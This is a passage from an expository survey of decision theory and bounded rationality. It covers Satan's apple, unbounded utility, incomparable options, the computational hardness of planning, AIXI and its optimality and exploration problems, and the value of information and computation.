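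Arntzenius and colleagues accept the uncomfortable conclusion that if Eve can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice has no influence on her later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece. They think she makes no mistake and suffers only because she can't commit herself. To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles deciding for her, each about one piece. Adviser 37 can't influence the others, so the only difference he can make is to get Eve some more apple. If the advisers are alike, his refusing would be evidence that the others refuse too, and an evidential decision theorist would count that in favour of refusing. Arntzenius and colleagues don't count it, because they are causal decision theorists, who consider only what an act brings about.

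Even the power to bind herself might not save Eve unless it were perfectly reliable. The philosopher Jamie Dreier pointed out that if she had an independent chance of just 0.0000001 of giving in at each later piece, she would be certain to take infinitely many. If only a million pieces were left, with the same chance of giving in at each, she would have about a 90% chance of refusing them all.

Plans are more useful to an agent that has no reason to abandon them. In another of their examples, Fred has to say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he never has a reason to abandon a plan to say "1" every time, whereas Eve has a reason to abandon her plan at every piece.

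Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects the principle behind this defence, that a decision rule isn't at fault if it leads to disaster only when agents can't bind themselves. He shows that the principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory. Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, compare Eve to a person with circular preferences, who is open to a "money pump", a series of swaps that each seem worth paying for but lead back to the starting point. Philosophers often treat this vulnerability as proof that someone's preferences are irrational, but Eve shares it, and her preferences have no obvious defect. Bartha, Barker and Hájek conclude that if neither binding nor a better account of deliberation solves the puzzle, money-pump arguments are invalid.

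Eve may well be blameless, but someone designing an agent also cares about how well it does. A designer who expects the agent to face such a series of offers can build it to stop at a million pieces, and it will do better than a machine that reconsiders each time. The puzzle also disappears if the limit is finite. If Eve is expelled for taking more than a million pieces, a million is the best number to take, and Satan's argument fails for the next piece because taking it would get her expelled.

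### A perfect agent with no best world

Rubio asks what a perfect agent would do in a position like Eve's. His example is God choosing which world to create, assuming that for every possible world there is a better one. God would then have no best option, despite lacking no power or knowledge.

Eve could postpone the decision by taking one piece a day forever, and on no day would she have taken infinitely many. But postponing doesn't always help. In an example Rubio borrows from Bartha and colleagues, St Peter lets you choose how many days to spend in heaven by making a mark for each day in an infinitely long notebook, but you have to make the marks in hell. If you keep adding days, you never get to heaven, just as a God who always went on to consider a better world would never create one.

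Rubio derives a paradox from two plausible rules. The first is that choosing the worst of several options is impermissible. The second is that removing options from a list never makes a permissible option impermissible. If every world has a better one, we can take any world and cut the list down to that world and the ones better than it. It is now the worst on the list, so choosing it is impermissible. By the second rule, it must already have been impermissible on the full list. The same argument applies to every world, so if a perfect God exists necessarily and can't act impermissibly, no world is possible.

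Since a world exists, at least one of the argument's assumptions must be false. Rubio thinks that theists should follow the philosopher Marilyn McCord Adams in denying that moral or rational norms limit what God may create. He accepts the consequence that God could create even very bad worlds.

Most of this argument doesn't depend on theology. If you receive n units for naming n, the same two rules make every number impermissible. You could avoid this dilemma by rejecting the ban on the worst option. Rubio defends the ban on the grounds that the worst option is no better than any alternative, so no comparison favors it. That reason is weak when the options are nearly equal. In the game that pays 1 – 1/n, suppose you may only name numbers from a billion upwards. A billion is then the worst choice, but any other choice would pay less than a billionth of a unit more.

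Another response is to choose anything good enough. Rubio objects to this with his blank cheque example. If "good enough" means at least $77, no cheque qualifies, and an agent that falls back on maximising finds no maximum either. A two-part rule can deal with this case by permitting any option that reaches the threshold or, if none does, any option within a cent of the supremum. The rule always permits something, and it never permits one option while forbidding a better one. It also respects Rubio's second rule about removing options, so it gives up only the ban on the worst. But someone has to pick the threshold, and in the game with no supremum, a higher threshold would always have given a better result.

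### Bounded and unbounded utility

A bounded utility function is one whose values stay between two fixed limits. It doesn't guarantee a best option, as the game that pays 1 – 1/n shows, but an agent with such a function can always choose an option whose utility is as close as it likes to the supremum. Without a bound, even bets that look favourable can cause trouble.

In a puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Vann McGee, Ivan will toss a coin until it lands tails. He offers an endless series of bets to someone who values every dollar equally. The table shows what the first four bets pay, in dollars.

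| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | –4 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss 2 | 0 | +9 | –10 | 0 |
| Toss 3 | 0 | 0 | +21 | –22 |
| Toss 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +45 |

Bet 1 also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. Every bet has a positive expected value. The first is worth $1.50, the second 25 cents, and each later bet half as much as the one before it. The first N bets together are worth 2 – 1/2ᴺ dollars on average, so each extra bet brings the total closer to $2. But anyone who takes all of them is certain to lose $1, because the next bet always loses a dollar more than the winning bet pays.

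McGee argues that anyone with an unbounded utility function is open to a sure loss of this kind, and the blog post *Trust in Bayes* also discusses this argument. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that the agent needn't take all the bets, just as Eve needn't take every piece. They also doubt that unbounded utility is the problem, since infinity causes similar oddities without it. For example, if infinitely many friends stand in a line and friend n hands n dollars to friend n – 1, everyone who hands money over ends up a dollar richer.

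The St Petersburg game is a single gamble with infinite expected value. It pays 2 units if a coin first lands tails on toss 1, 4 if on toss 2, 8 if on toss 3, and so on, so each possible result adds 1 to the expected value. An agent whose utility equals the payout would give up any finite amount to play. Yet the game always pays a finite amount, so whatever the agent won, it would prefer to hand back the prize and play again. Finite resources remove this problem. If the bank can pay at most 2⁴⁰ units (about a trillion), the game's expected value is only 41 units.

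The problem of small chances remains. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man called Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life was long enough. They consider his preferences perfectly coherent and show that only an unbounded utility function can represent them. But suppose someone values each year of life equally and must choose between 50 more years for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of 100 billion years, with immediate death otherwise. The gamble has an expected value of 100 years, so this person takes it and almost certainly dies.

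A bound on utility can prevent this, but it has drawbacks. Let the utility of t more years be t/(t + 100), which rises towards 1. Then 50 years for certain is worth a third, and the one-in-a-billion gamble is worth less than a billionth. But someone with this utility function who expected to live a million more years would turn down a trillion years if getting them carried a one-in-5,000 risk of immediate death. If the same formula measured the value of saving lives, rescuing the millionth person would count for about a hundred-millionth as much as rescuing the first.

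A finite universe might limit utility, but the limit could be too high to rule out gambles on tiny chances. If the best possible outcome were worth 10⁴⁰ units, a one-in-10³⁰ chance of it would still be worth 10 billion units. A limit low enough to rule out such gambles would make the agent nearly indifferent between some outcomes that most people consider very different.

### Options that the agent cannot fully rank

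A choice may have no best option even when there are only three. Suppose the courier has offers of a driving job at £30,000 a year, a place to train as a nurse, and the same driving job at £29,000. The first offer is better than the third. The courier doesn't think either driving at £30,000 or nursing is better than the other. They aren't equally good either, because then nursing would be better than driving at £29,000, and the courier can't rank those two.

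The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes options that are at least as good as every other from options that are not worse than any other. Jitendranath (2024), in *Optimization and Beyond*, calls the first kind "optimal" and, following Sen, the second kind "maximal". None of the courier's offers is optimal, but nursing and the better-paid driving job are both maximal because no offer on the list is better than either. A finite list always contains a maximal option if the ranking has no cycles. Sen argued at length in 1997 that choosing a maximal option is rationally justified.

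This advice is sensible for a single choice but can go wrong over a series of choices. The courier might accept the £30,000 driving job, leave it for nursing, and then leave nursing for the £29,000 driving job. Sen's rule permits each swap on its own, but the courier ends up with a worse job than the first one. A plan solves this more easily than it solved Eve's problem. The courier only has to remember the first job and refuse to finish with anything worse, and never has a reason to break that plan.

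The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an agent that considers several utility functions permissible should choose only options that come out best on at least one of them, or on a weighted average of them. This test is stricter than ruling out dominated options. Suppose one job scores 10 for money and 0 for interest, a second scores 0 for money and 10 for interest, and a compromise job scores 4 on both. The compromise is undominated, because neither of the other jobs beats it on both scales. But whatever weight money gets, one of the other jobs has a weighted average of at least 5, while the compromise always has 4, so Levi's test excludes it. That seems right if the agent just hasn't settled on the weights, but less obviously right if money and interest can't be put on a common scale.

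Jitendranath thinks Sen's rule makes some choices look too easy. In Sophie's Choice, a Nazi guard tells a mother that one of her two children will live and that she has to choose which. Neither option is better than the other, so by Sen's rule she has a rationally justified choice. Jitendranath finds this counterintuitive because he considers her case a paradigm of a hard choice, which he defines as one where no option is rationally justified.

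He also gives a formal argument. Suppose that choosing from a list isn't hard, and neither is choosing between your pick and a new option. He claims that adding the new option to the list then can't make the choice hard. For example, a doctor who has diagnosed tuberculosis, and who can tell whether tuberculosis or Covid-19 is the better diagnosis, doesn't face a hard choice when a nurse suggests Covid-19. By Sen's rule, no choice between two options is hard, because at least one of them is undominated. Adding options one at a time would then never produce a hard choice, so no choice would be hard.

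Someone who agrees with Sen could accept this conclusion about "hard choices" in Jitendranath's sense. Sophie's situation is terrible because she will lose a child whichever one she names, and it could be just as terrible if neither choice would be a mistake.

When a ranking is circular, every option may rank below another. Suppose three people vote on a, b and c. One ranks them a, b, c, another b, c, a, and the last c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. Jitendranath recommends treating all the options in such a circle as equally good and picking any of them. That settles a single choice among the three, but the group could still vote to swap a for c, then c for b, then b for a, paying a small fee for each swap, and end up poorer with the option it started with.

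More computing power doesn't fill every gap in a ranking. If the courier can't compare driving with nursing because they don't know what a nurse's day is like, a superintelligence could tell them. But the courier might know everything about both jobs and still have no settled view of how much pay they would give up for more interesting work. The superintelligence could then describe both lives in perfect detail without finding that either was better.

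## Computing and learning the best action

The courier's round has a best option, unlike the ever-improving wine. Finding it may still take too much calculation or require facts the courier doesn't have. If one-way streets make the direction of travel matter, the 20 stops have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, twice as many as if direction didn't matter. A computer that checked a billion orders a second would take about 77 years.

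### A long list with a short cut

The computer can find the quickest route without checking them all. Suppose the courier has visited nine stops and arrived at a tenth. The courier could have visited those nine in 362,880 different orders, but only the quickest matters, because the rest of the job is the same in every case. The computer can record that order and discard the others. It does this for every group of stops and every possible last stop, starting with small groups and using the results to work out larger ones.

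This method, called dynamic programming, takes at most about n² × 2ⁿ steps for n stops. For 20 stops that is about 4 × 10⁸ steps, which the same computer can do in less than half a second. The answer is as good as the one it would have reached after 77 years. The method assumes that the computer has the travel times, and that leaving a stop earlier never gets the courier home later.

A huge number of options doesn't by itself put the best one out of reach, though Heylighen (2026) argues otherwise in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. He counts about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible lines of play in a chess game, and 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000. He calls both searches "absolutely uncomputable". Following a similar argument made by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby in 1972, he adds that all the particles in the universe working together could not search every option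 in a realistic problem.

The chess figure is too small to support this. Roughly 10⁸⁰ particles, each checking a billion lines a second, would finish in less than half a second. The figure for replies is large enough, because the same particles would have checked only about 4 × 10¹⁰⁶ of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ replies since the Big Bang. But an agent may be able to find the best reply without checking them all. If the value of a reply were the sum of a score for each pair of neighbouring words, dynamic programming could find the best one in about 50 billion steps. It would record only the best opening for each combination of length and final word. If the value of one reply gave no information about the value of any other, there would be no such shortcut.

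Heylighen's better argument is that the variables in real decisions interact. In his example, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites increases the risk of rust. Because of such interactions, an agent can't score each part of a plan separately and add up the results. But the courier's stops interact too, since the best next stop depends on all the stops that are left, and there is still a short cut. To show that no computer could find the best option, someone would need a proof that covers every possible method.

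### Where the short cuts run out

Dynamic programming also soon becomes too slow. Each extra stop slightly more than doubles the work, so a computer 1,000 times faster could handle only about 29 stops in the time the first computer takes for 20.

Physics also limits how much faster computers can get. Heylighen mentions that chips can't keep shrinking once their parts approach the size of atoms. Energy is another limit, because by Landauer's principle a computer at room temperature gives off at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for every bit it erases. Suppose a machine erased one bit per step and ran on the Sun's entire output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Using dynamic programming, it could plan a round of 148 stops, the average in Amazon's data, in about a minute. A round of 200 stops would take about 15 billion years, longer than the universe has existed. A colder machine, or one that erased fewer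 bits, could do more with the same energy, but being 1,000 times more efficient would add only about ten stops.

That calculation applies to one method. Other programs can rule out large groups of orders at once, and they have found provably shortest tours through tens of thousands of points. But nobody has found a method that is guaranteed to be fast on every map. Computer scientists usually call a method fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. If a polynomial-time method existed for the courier's problem, there would be one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that some of these problems have no polynomial-time method, but nobody has proved this conjecture, which is written P ≠ NP.

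Planning is harder still when the agent can't see everything that matters. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) summarises the main results. If the agent always sees the state of its environment, and the next state depends only on the present one and the agent's action, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time. If the agent sees only part of the state, even deciding whether any policy is worth more than a given amount is "PSPACE-complete", which means it is as hard as any problem a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. If the plan may also go on for ever, the question is undecidable, which means no program can answer it correctly in every case, even with unlimited time and memory.

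The best action is harder to compute when an agent has a partial view, because it has to take its whole history into account. Suppose a courier can't see the bridge and relies on a radio, which gives one of two reports before each decision after the first. Over ten decisions with two possible actions each, a policy has to specify an action for each of 1,023 possible sequences of reports, so there are 2¹⁰²³ policies. The courier's computer doesn't have to check each policy, because it can work backwards through a tree of actions and reports with 4¹⁰ branches, or about a million. But for 100 decisions, the tree would have more than 10⁶⁰ branches.

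### Hard in the worst case

A single decision with only a few options can also be hard. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that knows exactly how a signal is produced and must choose an action after seeing it, like a regulator who understands every step of a drug trial and then receives the result. The possible states, the actions and their utilities are fixed, and only the description of the process can grow. Unless one action is best in every state, no polynomial-time method always finds the action with the highest expected utility, assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ PP.

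Liu proves this by building a counting problem into the signal. The problem is to decide whether more than half of a logical circuit's possible inputs make it output 1. For any circuit, Liu constructs a process whose signal favours one action if the answer is yes and another if it is no. An agent that always chose correctly could therefore solve the counting problem, which computer scientists believe takes more than polynomial time in the worst case.

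Accepting a slightly worse action doesn't make the problem easier if the guarantee has to hold after every signal. Suppose approving a safe drug is worth 10 and rejecting it 5, while approving a dangerous drug is worth 2 and rejecting it 10. A regulator who rejects everything always gets at least half the value of the best action. Liu's theorem implies that no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee even 51% after every signal unless P = NP. The zero of the value scale is arbitrary, but moving it doesn't make the problem easier either. If we added 100 to all four values, rejecting everything would guarantee about 95%, but guaranteeing any more would be just as hard.

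The problem becomes manageable if the agent only has to do well on average and the number of possible signals isn't too large. The agent can then simulate the process many times and see which action did best in the runs that produced the signal it received. Liu shows that this method can achieve any fixed percentage below 100% of the best average value, with any fixed confidence below 100%.

Worst-case results like these describe the hardest cases in a whole family of problems, whose size has no limit. A particular courier may have a map for which the best route is easy to find. Even when a type of planning problem is undecidable, a clever enough planner may be able to prove which policy is best in the case it faces. An agent can also sometimes avoid hard problems. For example, a delivery company can divide a city into districts of 20 stops and find the best order for each, although the combined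 plan may be worse than the best plan for the whole city.

### AIXI

So far the agent has known how its environment works. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) distinguishes this kind of planning from reinforcement learning, in which an agent must learn how its environment works by acting and observing the rewards. The best-known theoretical account of an ideal learner is AIXI, which *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) presents as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

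At each step, AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. It discards those that conflict with what it has seen so far and gives more weight to shorter programs, halving the weight for each extra bit. It then takes the first action of the plan with the highest weighted total of future rewards. As a formula, the action at step k is

a_k = arg max_a max_p Σ_q 2^(–ℓ(q)) × V(p, q)

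Here q is a program that fits the agent's history, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. The policy p also fits the history and takes action a next, and V(p, q) is the total reward that p would receive from q between now and a chosen last step. "Arg max" means the action that makes the expression after it largest.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The first has eight times the weight of the second, so the weights are 8/9 and 1/9. If going left would earn 5 under the first program and 0 under the second, going left has a weighted value of about 4.4. If going right would earn 4 under the first and 20 under the second, its weighted value is about 5.8. AIXI therefore goes right, even though left is better under the more likely program.

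The weights come from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. If a predictor that knew the true probabilities would make E errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most E plus some multiple of √E, provided that a computer could calculate those probabilities.

No computer can follow AIXI's rule exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general method can tell whether a program that has produced nothing yet ever will. A weaker standard requires only a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one, even if nobody can tell when it has. Leike and Hutter call such an answer "limit computable", and they think any ideal of a perfect agent should at least meet this standard. They prove that AIXI, as originally defined for an endless future, does not meet it.

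One reason is that two actions might be exactly equal in value, so a program that kept refining its estimates might switch between them for ever. Accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best solves this. The other reason is that the original definition counts rewards only if the environment never stops producing observations, which no finite calculation can confirm. Leike and Hutter avoid this by adding up the rewards step by step. With both changes, the agent is limit computable and comes within ε of the maximum expected reward, though it has no way to determine when its current answer has become good enough.

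Hutter's own response was AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. It admits only programs for which it can find a proof, up to a certain length, that they never overestimate their reward.

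Each decision takes time proportional to 2ˡ × t. With l = 100, enough for about 12 characters of text, there are about 10³⁰ programs, and running a billion of them a second would take 40 trillion years. Before the first decision, AIXItl also has to check every possible proof up to the length limit, which usually takes much longer still. Hutter admits that the factor 2ˡ is unreasonably large. He also points out that AIXItl may do worse than a good program that can't justify its choices by proof. (A later variant, Self-AIXI, predicts its own actions instead of searching through plans.)

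AIXI is useful as an ideal partly because it separates a shortage of computation from a shortage of experience. Suppose an agent has an RSA-encrypted message and the public key. The key already determines how to decrypt the message, so AIXI has almost nothing to learn. A real computer would fail because finding the prime factors of a large number takes too long. In other cases, the agent lacks experience, and unlimited computation would not help.

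### Two doors

Suppose an agent has to go through one of two doors and can never come back. In world A, the left door leads to a reward of 1 every day forever, and the right door leads to a reward of 0. In world B, the rewards are swapped. Nothing the agent can observe beforehand shows which world it is in.

No policy, including AIXI's, can come close to the best in every environment, which Hutter shows with an example like this one. Going left is the best policy in world A and the worst in world B, and the reverse is true of going right. Tossing a coin to choose gives an expected reward of half a unit a day in either world, which is half a unit a day less than the best policy gives.

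The problem is that the agent gets no second chance. If it goes through the wrong door, it learns which world it is in just as quickly, but it can't go back and use the knowledge. Hutter also considers environments in which one of N possible outputs is right and the agent can keep trying. A safe with a ten-digit combination is similar, if the owner allows unlimited attempts. An unlucky agent might fail 9,999,999,999 times, but after that it could open the safe whenever it liked.

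Hutter suggests it would be fairer to count the wrong door as a single mistake, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly. That is reasonable for assigning blame, but it doesn't improve the result for the agent or anyone who depends on it.

### When every policy is undominated

If no policy is best in every environment, we might look for one that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every policy has it if the environments include all those that a computer could generate.

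No policy dominates one that makes a courier sit in the van all day. A rival policy could do so only if it chose differently after some shared history, since otherwise the two would always earn the same rewards. But some environment reproduces that history, then pays 1 for ever if the courier stays in the van and 0 for ever if the courier does anything else, so the rival does worse there. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment". It belongs in the class because a computer can generate it from one finite history and one action.

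The same argument shows that any policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal. A city that pays couriers to sit in vans is absurd, but it counts as much as a real city when we judge Pareto optimality. To make absurd environments count for less, we need a prior, which assigns a weight to each environment before the agent has any evidence.

### A prior that prevents exploration

AIXI already has a prior, but that prior depends on which programming language we use to measure program length. The choice of language matters little for pure prediction, because changing it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. An agent that acts, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter use this limitation to construct a "dogmatic prior" that can make AIXI follow almost any policy.

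In this construction, all values lie between 0 and 1, and the chosen policy is one that a computer could follow. A "hell" environment looks exactly like AIXI's usual mixture of possibilities as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent ever departs from it. A new prior gives the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, for a small ε. While the agent follows the policy, both predict the same observations, so no evidence can change their relative weights, and the agent continues to give the hell environment a probability of 1/(1 + ε).

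If ε is 0.01, this probability is about 99%. Disobeying is then worth at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099, even if it would bring the maximum reward whenever the threat was empty. Obeying is worth more whenever the policy's expected value under the usual mixture is above 0.01. So an agent that expects 0.02 from obeying will keep obeying and never find out that disobeying could have brought it 1. Similarly, a person who believes that leaving the village is fatal will stay and never see evidence to the contrary.

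A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than random guessing. Suppose AIXI has to predict a sequence of bits, and its prior favours a policy that gets only every third bit right. If AIXI plans far enough ahead for the threat to deter it from deviating, it keeps getting a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half.

Nobody has found a satisfactory test that rules out such a prior, though Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural. We could require the machine that defines the prior to run programs written for an ordinary machine with little translation. The dogmatic machine passes easily, because with ε = 0.01 it needs only seven extra bits. We could also require the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one with a short program. That program has to describe the favoured policy, but it can still be short if the policy is "do nothing". Both tests also need someone to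 decide which machine is ordinary.

Given the agent's prior, obeying is the best action in expectation. The fault is in the prior, and an agent that never explores won't correct it.

### Weaker standards

One response is to accept that "best" means best relative to a prior, as is already common for simpler problems. A gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds can start with a prior over the odds and maximise expected winnings, and statisticians widely regard the exact solution as optimal. AIXI is optimal in the same sense. But this standard doesn't let us say that one agent does better than another regardless of the prior. Leike and Hutter show that for some priors, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum.

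A second response is to require only that the agent does well eventually. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its shortfall from the best policy available in its current position shrinks towards zero. The strong version of this standard applies to the shortfall itself, and no agent can meet it in every computable environment. The weak version applies only to the average shortfall over time. An agent could meet the weak version and still choose badly on steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, because those are only 1,000 of the first million steps. AIXI fails even the weak version in some computable environments, but an agent called BayesExp, which adds periods of exploration, meets it in all of them.

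The phrase "in its current position" makes this standard much easier to satisfy. Once an agent has gone through the wrong door, every policy earns 0, so its shortfall is zero and it counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent can become weakly asymptotically optimal by walking into traps where the best policy is simple and the rewards are very low. They also note that BayesExp has to explore even when it knows that exploring is very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

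Thompson sampling is a less forced way to explore. The agent picks an environment at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that environment were real. Then it updates its probabilities and picks again. Under the dogmatic prior above, about one pick in 100 would come from the usual mixture, and the agent would then often try something forbidden. If it received any reward afterwards, it would know the threat was false.

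Leike proves that the value of Thompson sampling converges to that of the best policy, provided that the true environment is among the candidates. If the environment also allows the agent to recover from its mistakes, its total loss grows more slowly than the time it has been running, so the average loss per step approaches zero. (This total is its regret.)

Thompson sampling can lower the reward an agent expects. In the two-door example, suppose the agent is 90% sure that it is in world A. If it maximises expected reward, it goes left and expects 0.9 a day. If it uses Thompson sampling, it goes left 90% of the time and right 10% of the time, so it expects 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 a day. An experiment that could free the agent from a bad prior may instead take it through the wrong door, and neither rule lets the agent know in advance which will happen.

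### What more computing power changes

A superintelligence that runs on a computer can't follow AIXI's rule exactly or solve every undecidable planning problem, however fast it is. If the agent has a fixed lifetime, some program still contains its best policy as a finite table of what to do after each history. That program exists, just as the right combination for the safe does, but no general method can identify it.

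Exponential growth will also remain a problem if the standard conjectures are true. More computing power helps with particular cases and with approximate answers, and storing earlier results can help even more. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes how chess programs use tables that list the results of positions with only a few pieces left. Building a table takes a lot of computation, but a program can then look up a position instead of calculating ahead. Training can have a similar effect. A neural network that has learned from the values a chess engine assigns to moves can play strongly without searching.

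A large search can also find a good answer in a space far too big to search completely. Sunehag cites OpenAI's September 2026 report that about 10,000 AI agents produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow, using about 130 billion output tokens (words or pieces of words) over 88 hours. There are vastly more possible texts of that length than Heylighen's 10²⁰⁰⁰. But the agents needed only one valid proof and didn't have to show that it was the best.

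Computing power does less to make up for missing evidence. Heylighen argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in domains such as markets and societies, because the supply of reliable information for making predictions is limited. This argument is stronger than his one about the number of options, because no short cut can extract information that the evidence doesn't contain. But we can't infer from it how close people already are to the limit. A machine that could run more experiments, or find patterns in data we already have, might still learn far more than we do.

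Traps are hardest to deal with at the beginning. Hutter describes a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stops for good before it has learned to recharge. He says such a robot needs some built-in abilities, which he compares to animals' reflexes and the years of protection that children receive. A designer can build in a habit of recharging, or have someone ready to restart the robot so that it can learn from the mistake. But the designer has to know about the battery first. A faster processor would let the robot draw more conclusions from what it observes, but the robot would still stop if nothing it knew or saw suggested that batteries run out.

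## Deciding how long to think

An agent that can't find the best option in time has to stop looking at some point and act. Thinking is an action too, because it uses time, energy and attention that the agent could spend on something else. Each minute of planning at the depot delays the courier's return home by a minute, so a second minute is worthwhile if it shortens the round by three minutes on average. If a tenth minute would save only 20 seconds, the courier should leave before then.

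### Information that costs nothing

The simplest case is when an observation is free. In 1967 I. J. Good proved that an agent that maximises expected utility can't expect to do worse by making such an observation before it chooses. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we prefer probabilities based on more evidence. Ayer's example was a bet on a horse. We could work out the horse's chances knowing only that the champion jockey will ride it, or using everything else we know as well. Both probabilities may be correct relative to their evidence, but anyone would rather bet using the fuller evidence. Good showed that this preference follows from maximising expected utility.

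The courier can take the bridge, which takes 100 minutes if clear and 160 if jammed, or the detour, which always takes 120. With a one-in-four chance of a jam, the bridge averages 115 minutes. Suppose the courier can hear a free and reliable traffic report before leaving. The courier will then take the bridge when it is clear and the detour when it is jammed, for an average of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 120 = 105 minutes. The report saves ten minutes on average, although it changes the courier's route on only one day in four.

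The general proof rests on one inequality. Let f(j, k) be the probability of observing k multiplied by the expected utility of act j once the agent has observed k. Then

Σ_k max_j f(j, k) ≥ max_j Σ_k f(j, k)

On the left, the agent picks the best act for each possible observation, while on the right, it picks one act before observing anything. The left side can't be smaller, because an agent that looks first can still do whatever it would have done without looking. The two sides are equal if one act is best whatever the agent observes. For example, the courier should switch to the detour only if the chance of a jam rises above one in three, so a report that could never raise it that far is worth nothing.

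Good's forerunners included Frank Ramsey, who proved a similar result in a note he never published, and Janina Hosiasson, a logician from Warsaw who published two related arguments about repeated bets in 1931.

The theorem has exceptions if stated too broadly. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unrestricted conclusion "clearly false" and examines the proof's assumptions. One is that making the observation doesn't change how well any of the acts would turn out. A buyer who has a field surveyed for oil learns something useful, but the seller may notice the surveyors and raise the price.

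### Paying for a calculation

Thinking, unlike listening to a traffic report, brings in no new evidence. The standard theory requires an agent to know everything its evidence implies, and such an agent would gain nothing by thinking. To give a calculation a value, we have to let the agent be uncertain about facts that its evidence already implies.

Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, lets the agent treat logically impossible states as possible. In his example, one option pays $100. The other pays nothing if a given 500-digit number is prime, and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number but doesn't know whether it is prime. Lipman represents "prime" and "not prime" as two possible states, one of which a calculation eliminates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Good (1983) had suggested imagining an accomplice who knows the answer but won't tell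 you, and assigning probabilities to what the accomplice knows.

Suppose the agent considers the two states equally likely. Either option is then worth $100 on average. If the agent tests the number first, it gets $200 half the time and takes the safe $100 otherwise, which averages $150. The test is therefore worth up to $50. A computer can do it for much less than that, but someone working by hand should just pick an option.

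Good called the maximisation of expected utility "type I" rationality when it ignores the cost of thinking. In 1971 he defined "type II" rationality, in a phrase that Russell and Subramanian quote, as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a measure for individual steps of thought. The value of a computation c is

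VOC(c) = EU(choosing after c) – EU(choosing now) – cost of c

Suppose an agent's current choice is worth 10, and more thought has a 0.2 chance of revealing an option worth 13. If the agent finds nothing better, it keeps its current choice. The expected value of choosing after more thought is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 13 = 10.6, a gain of 0.6. The agent should think more if doing so uses up 0.5 of value, which leaves a net gain of 0.1, but should act at once if thinking uses up 0.7, which leaves a net loss of 0.1.

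Valuing each step separately can be a mistake. Suppose the current choice is worth 10, and taking a ferry is worth 16 if the ferry is running and has space, but 4 otherwise. Each condition has an independent one-in-two chance of holding. Before any checks, the ferry is worth 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 4 = 7. If the agent learns that the ferry is running, the ferry's value rises to 10, which still doesn't beat the current choice, so that check alone gains nothing. Nor does checking only for space. But an agent that makes both checks can expect 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 10 = 11.5, a gain of 1.5. If each check reduces the final value by 0.5, making both still leaves a net gain of 0.5, but an agent that looks only one step ahead would make neither.

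Many programs keep a usable answer ready and improve it for as long as they have time. A chess program can look two moves ahead, then three, then four, and play the best move it has found when the time for that move runs out. It still needs a rule for how much of its total time to use on each move.

### Thinking about whether to think

The agent in the first example needed to know that it had a 0.2 chance of finding an option worth 13, and estimating those numbers takes effort too. Thinking raises the agent's expected result from 10 to 10.1, after subtracting 0.5 for the effort. But if working out whether to think takes off another 0.15, the expected result falls to 9.95, which is less than the agent would get by acting immediately. To know in advance that the estimate wasn't worth making, the agent would have had to estimate the value of making it, which would also have taken effort.

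*Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* (Thorstad 2022) illustrates the regress with someone deciding how much to save for retirement. In the basic problem, the options are amounts of money. But the saver can also deliberate before choosing an amount, so a fuller description of the problem includes the different ways of deliberating. The saver can then deliberate about which of these to use, so the description has to include ways of doing that too, and so on without end.

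Even one level of reasoning about how to think may take a lot of computation. According to Russell and Subramanian, choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original problem. Good proposed a fairly simple way for a chess program to decide which positions to examine, but it was far from optimal. Russell and Subramanian avoid the difficulty by comparing whole programs, which is the idea behind bounded optimality.

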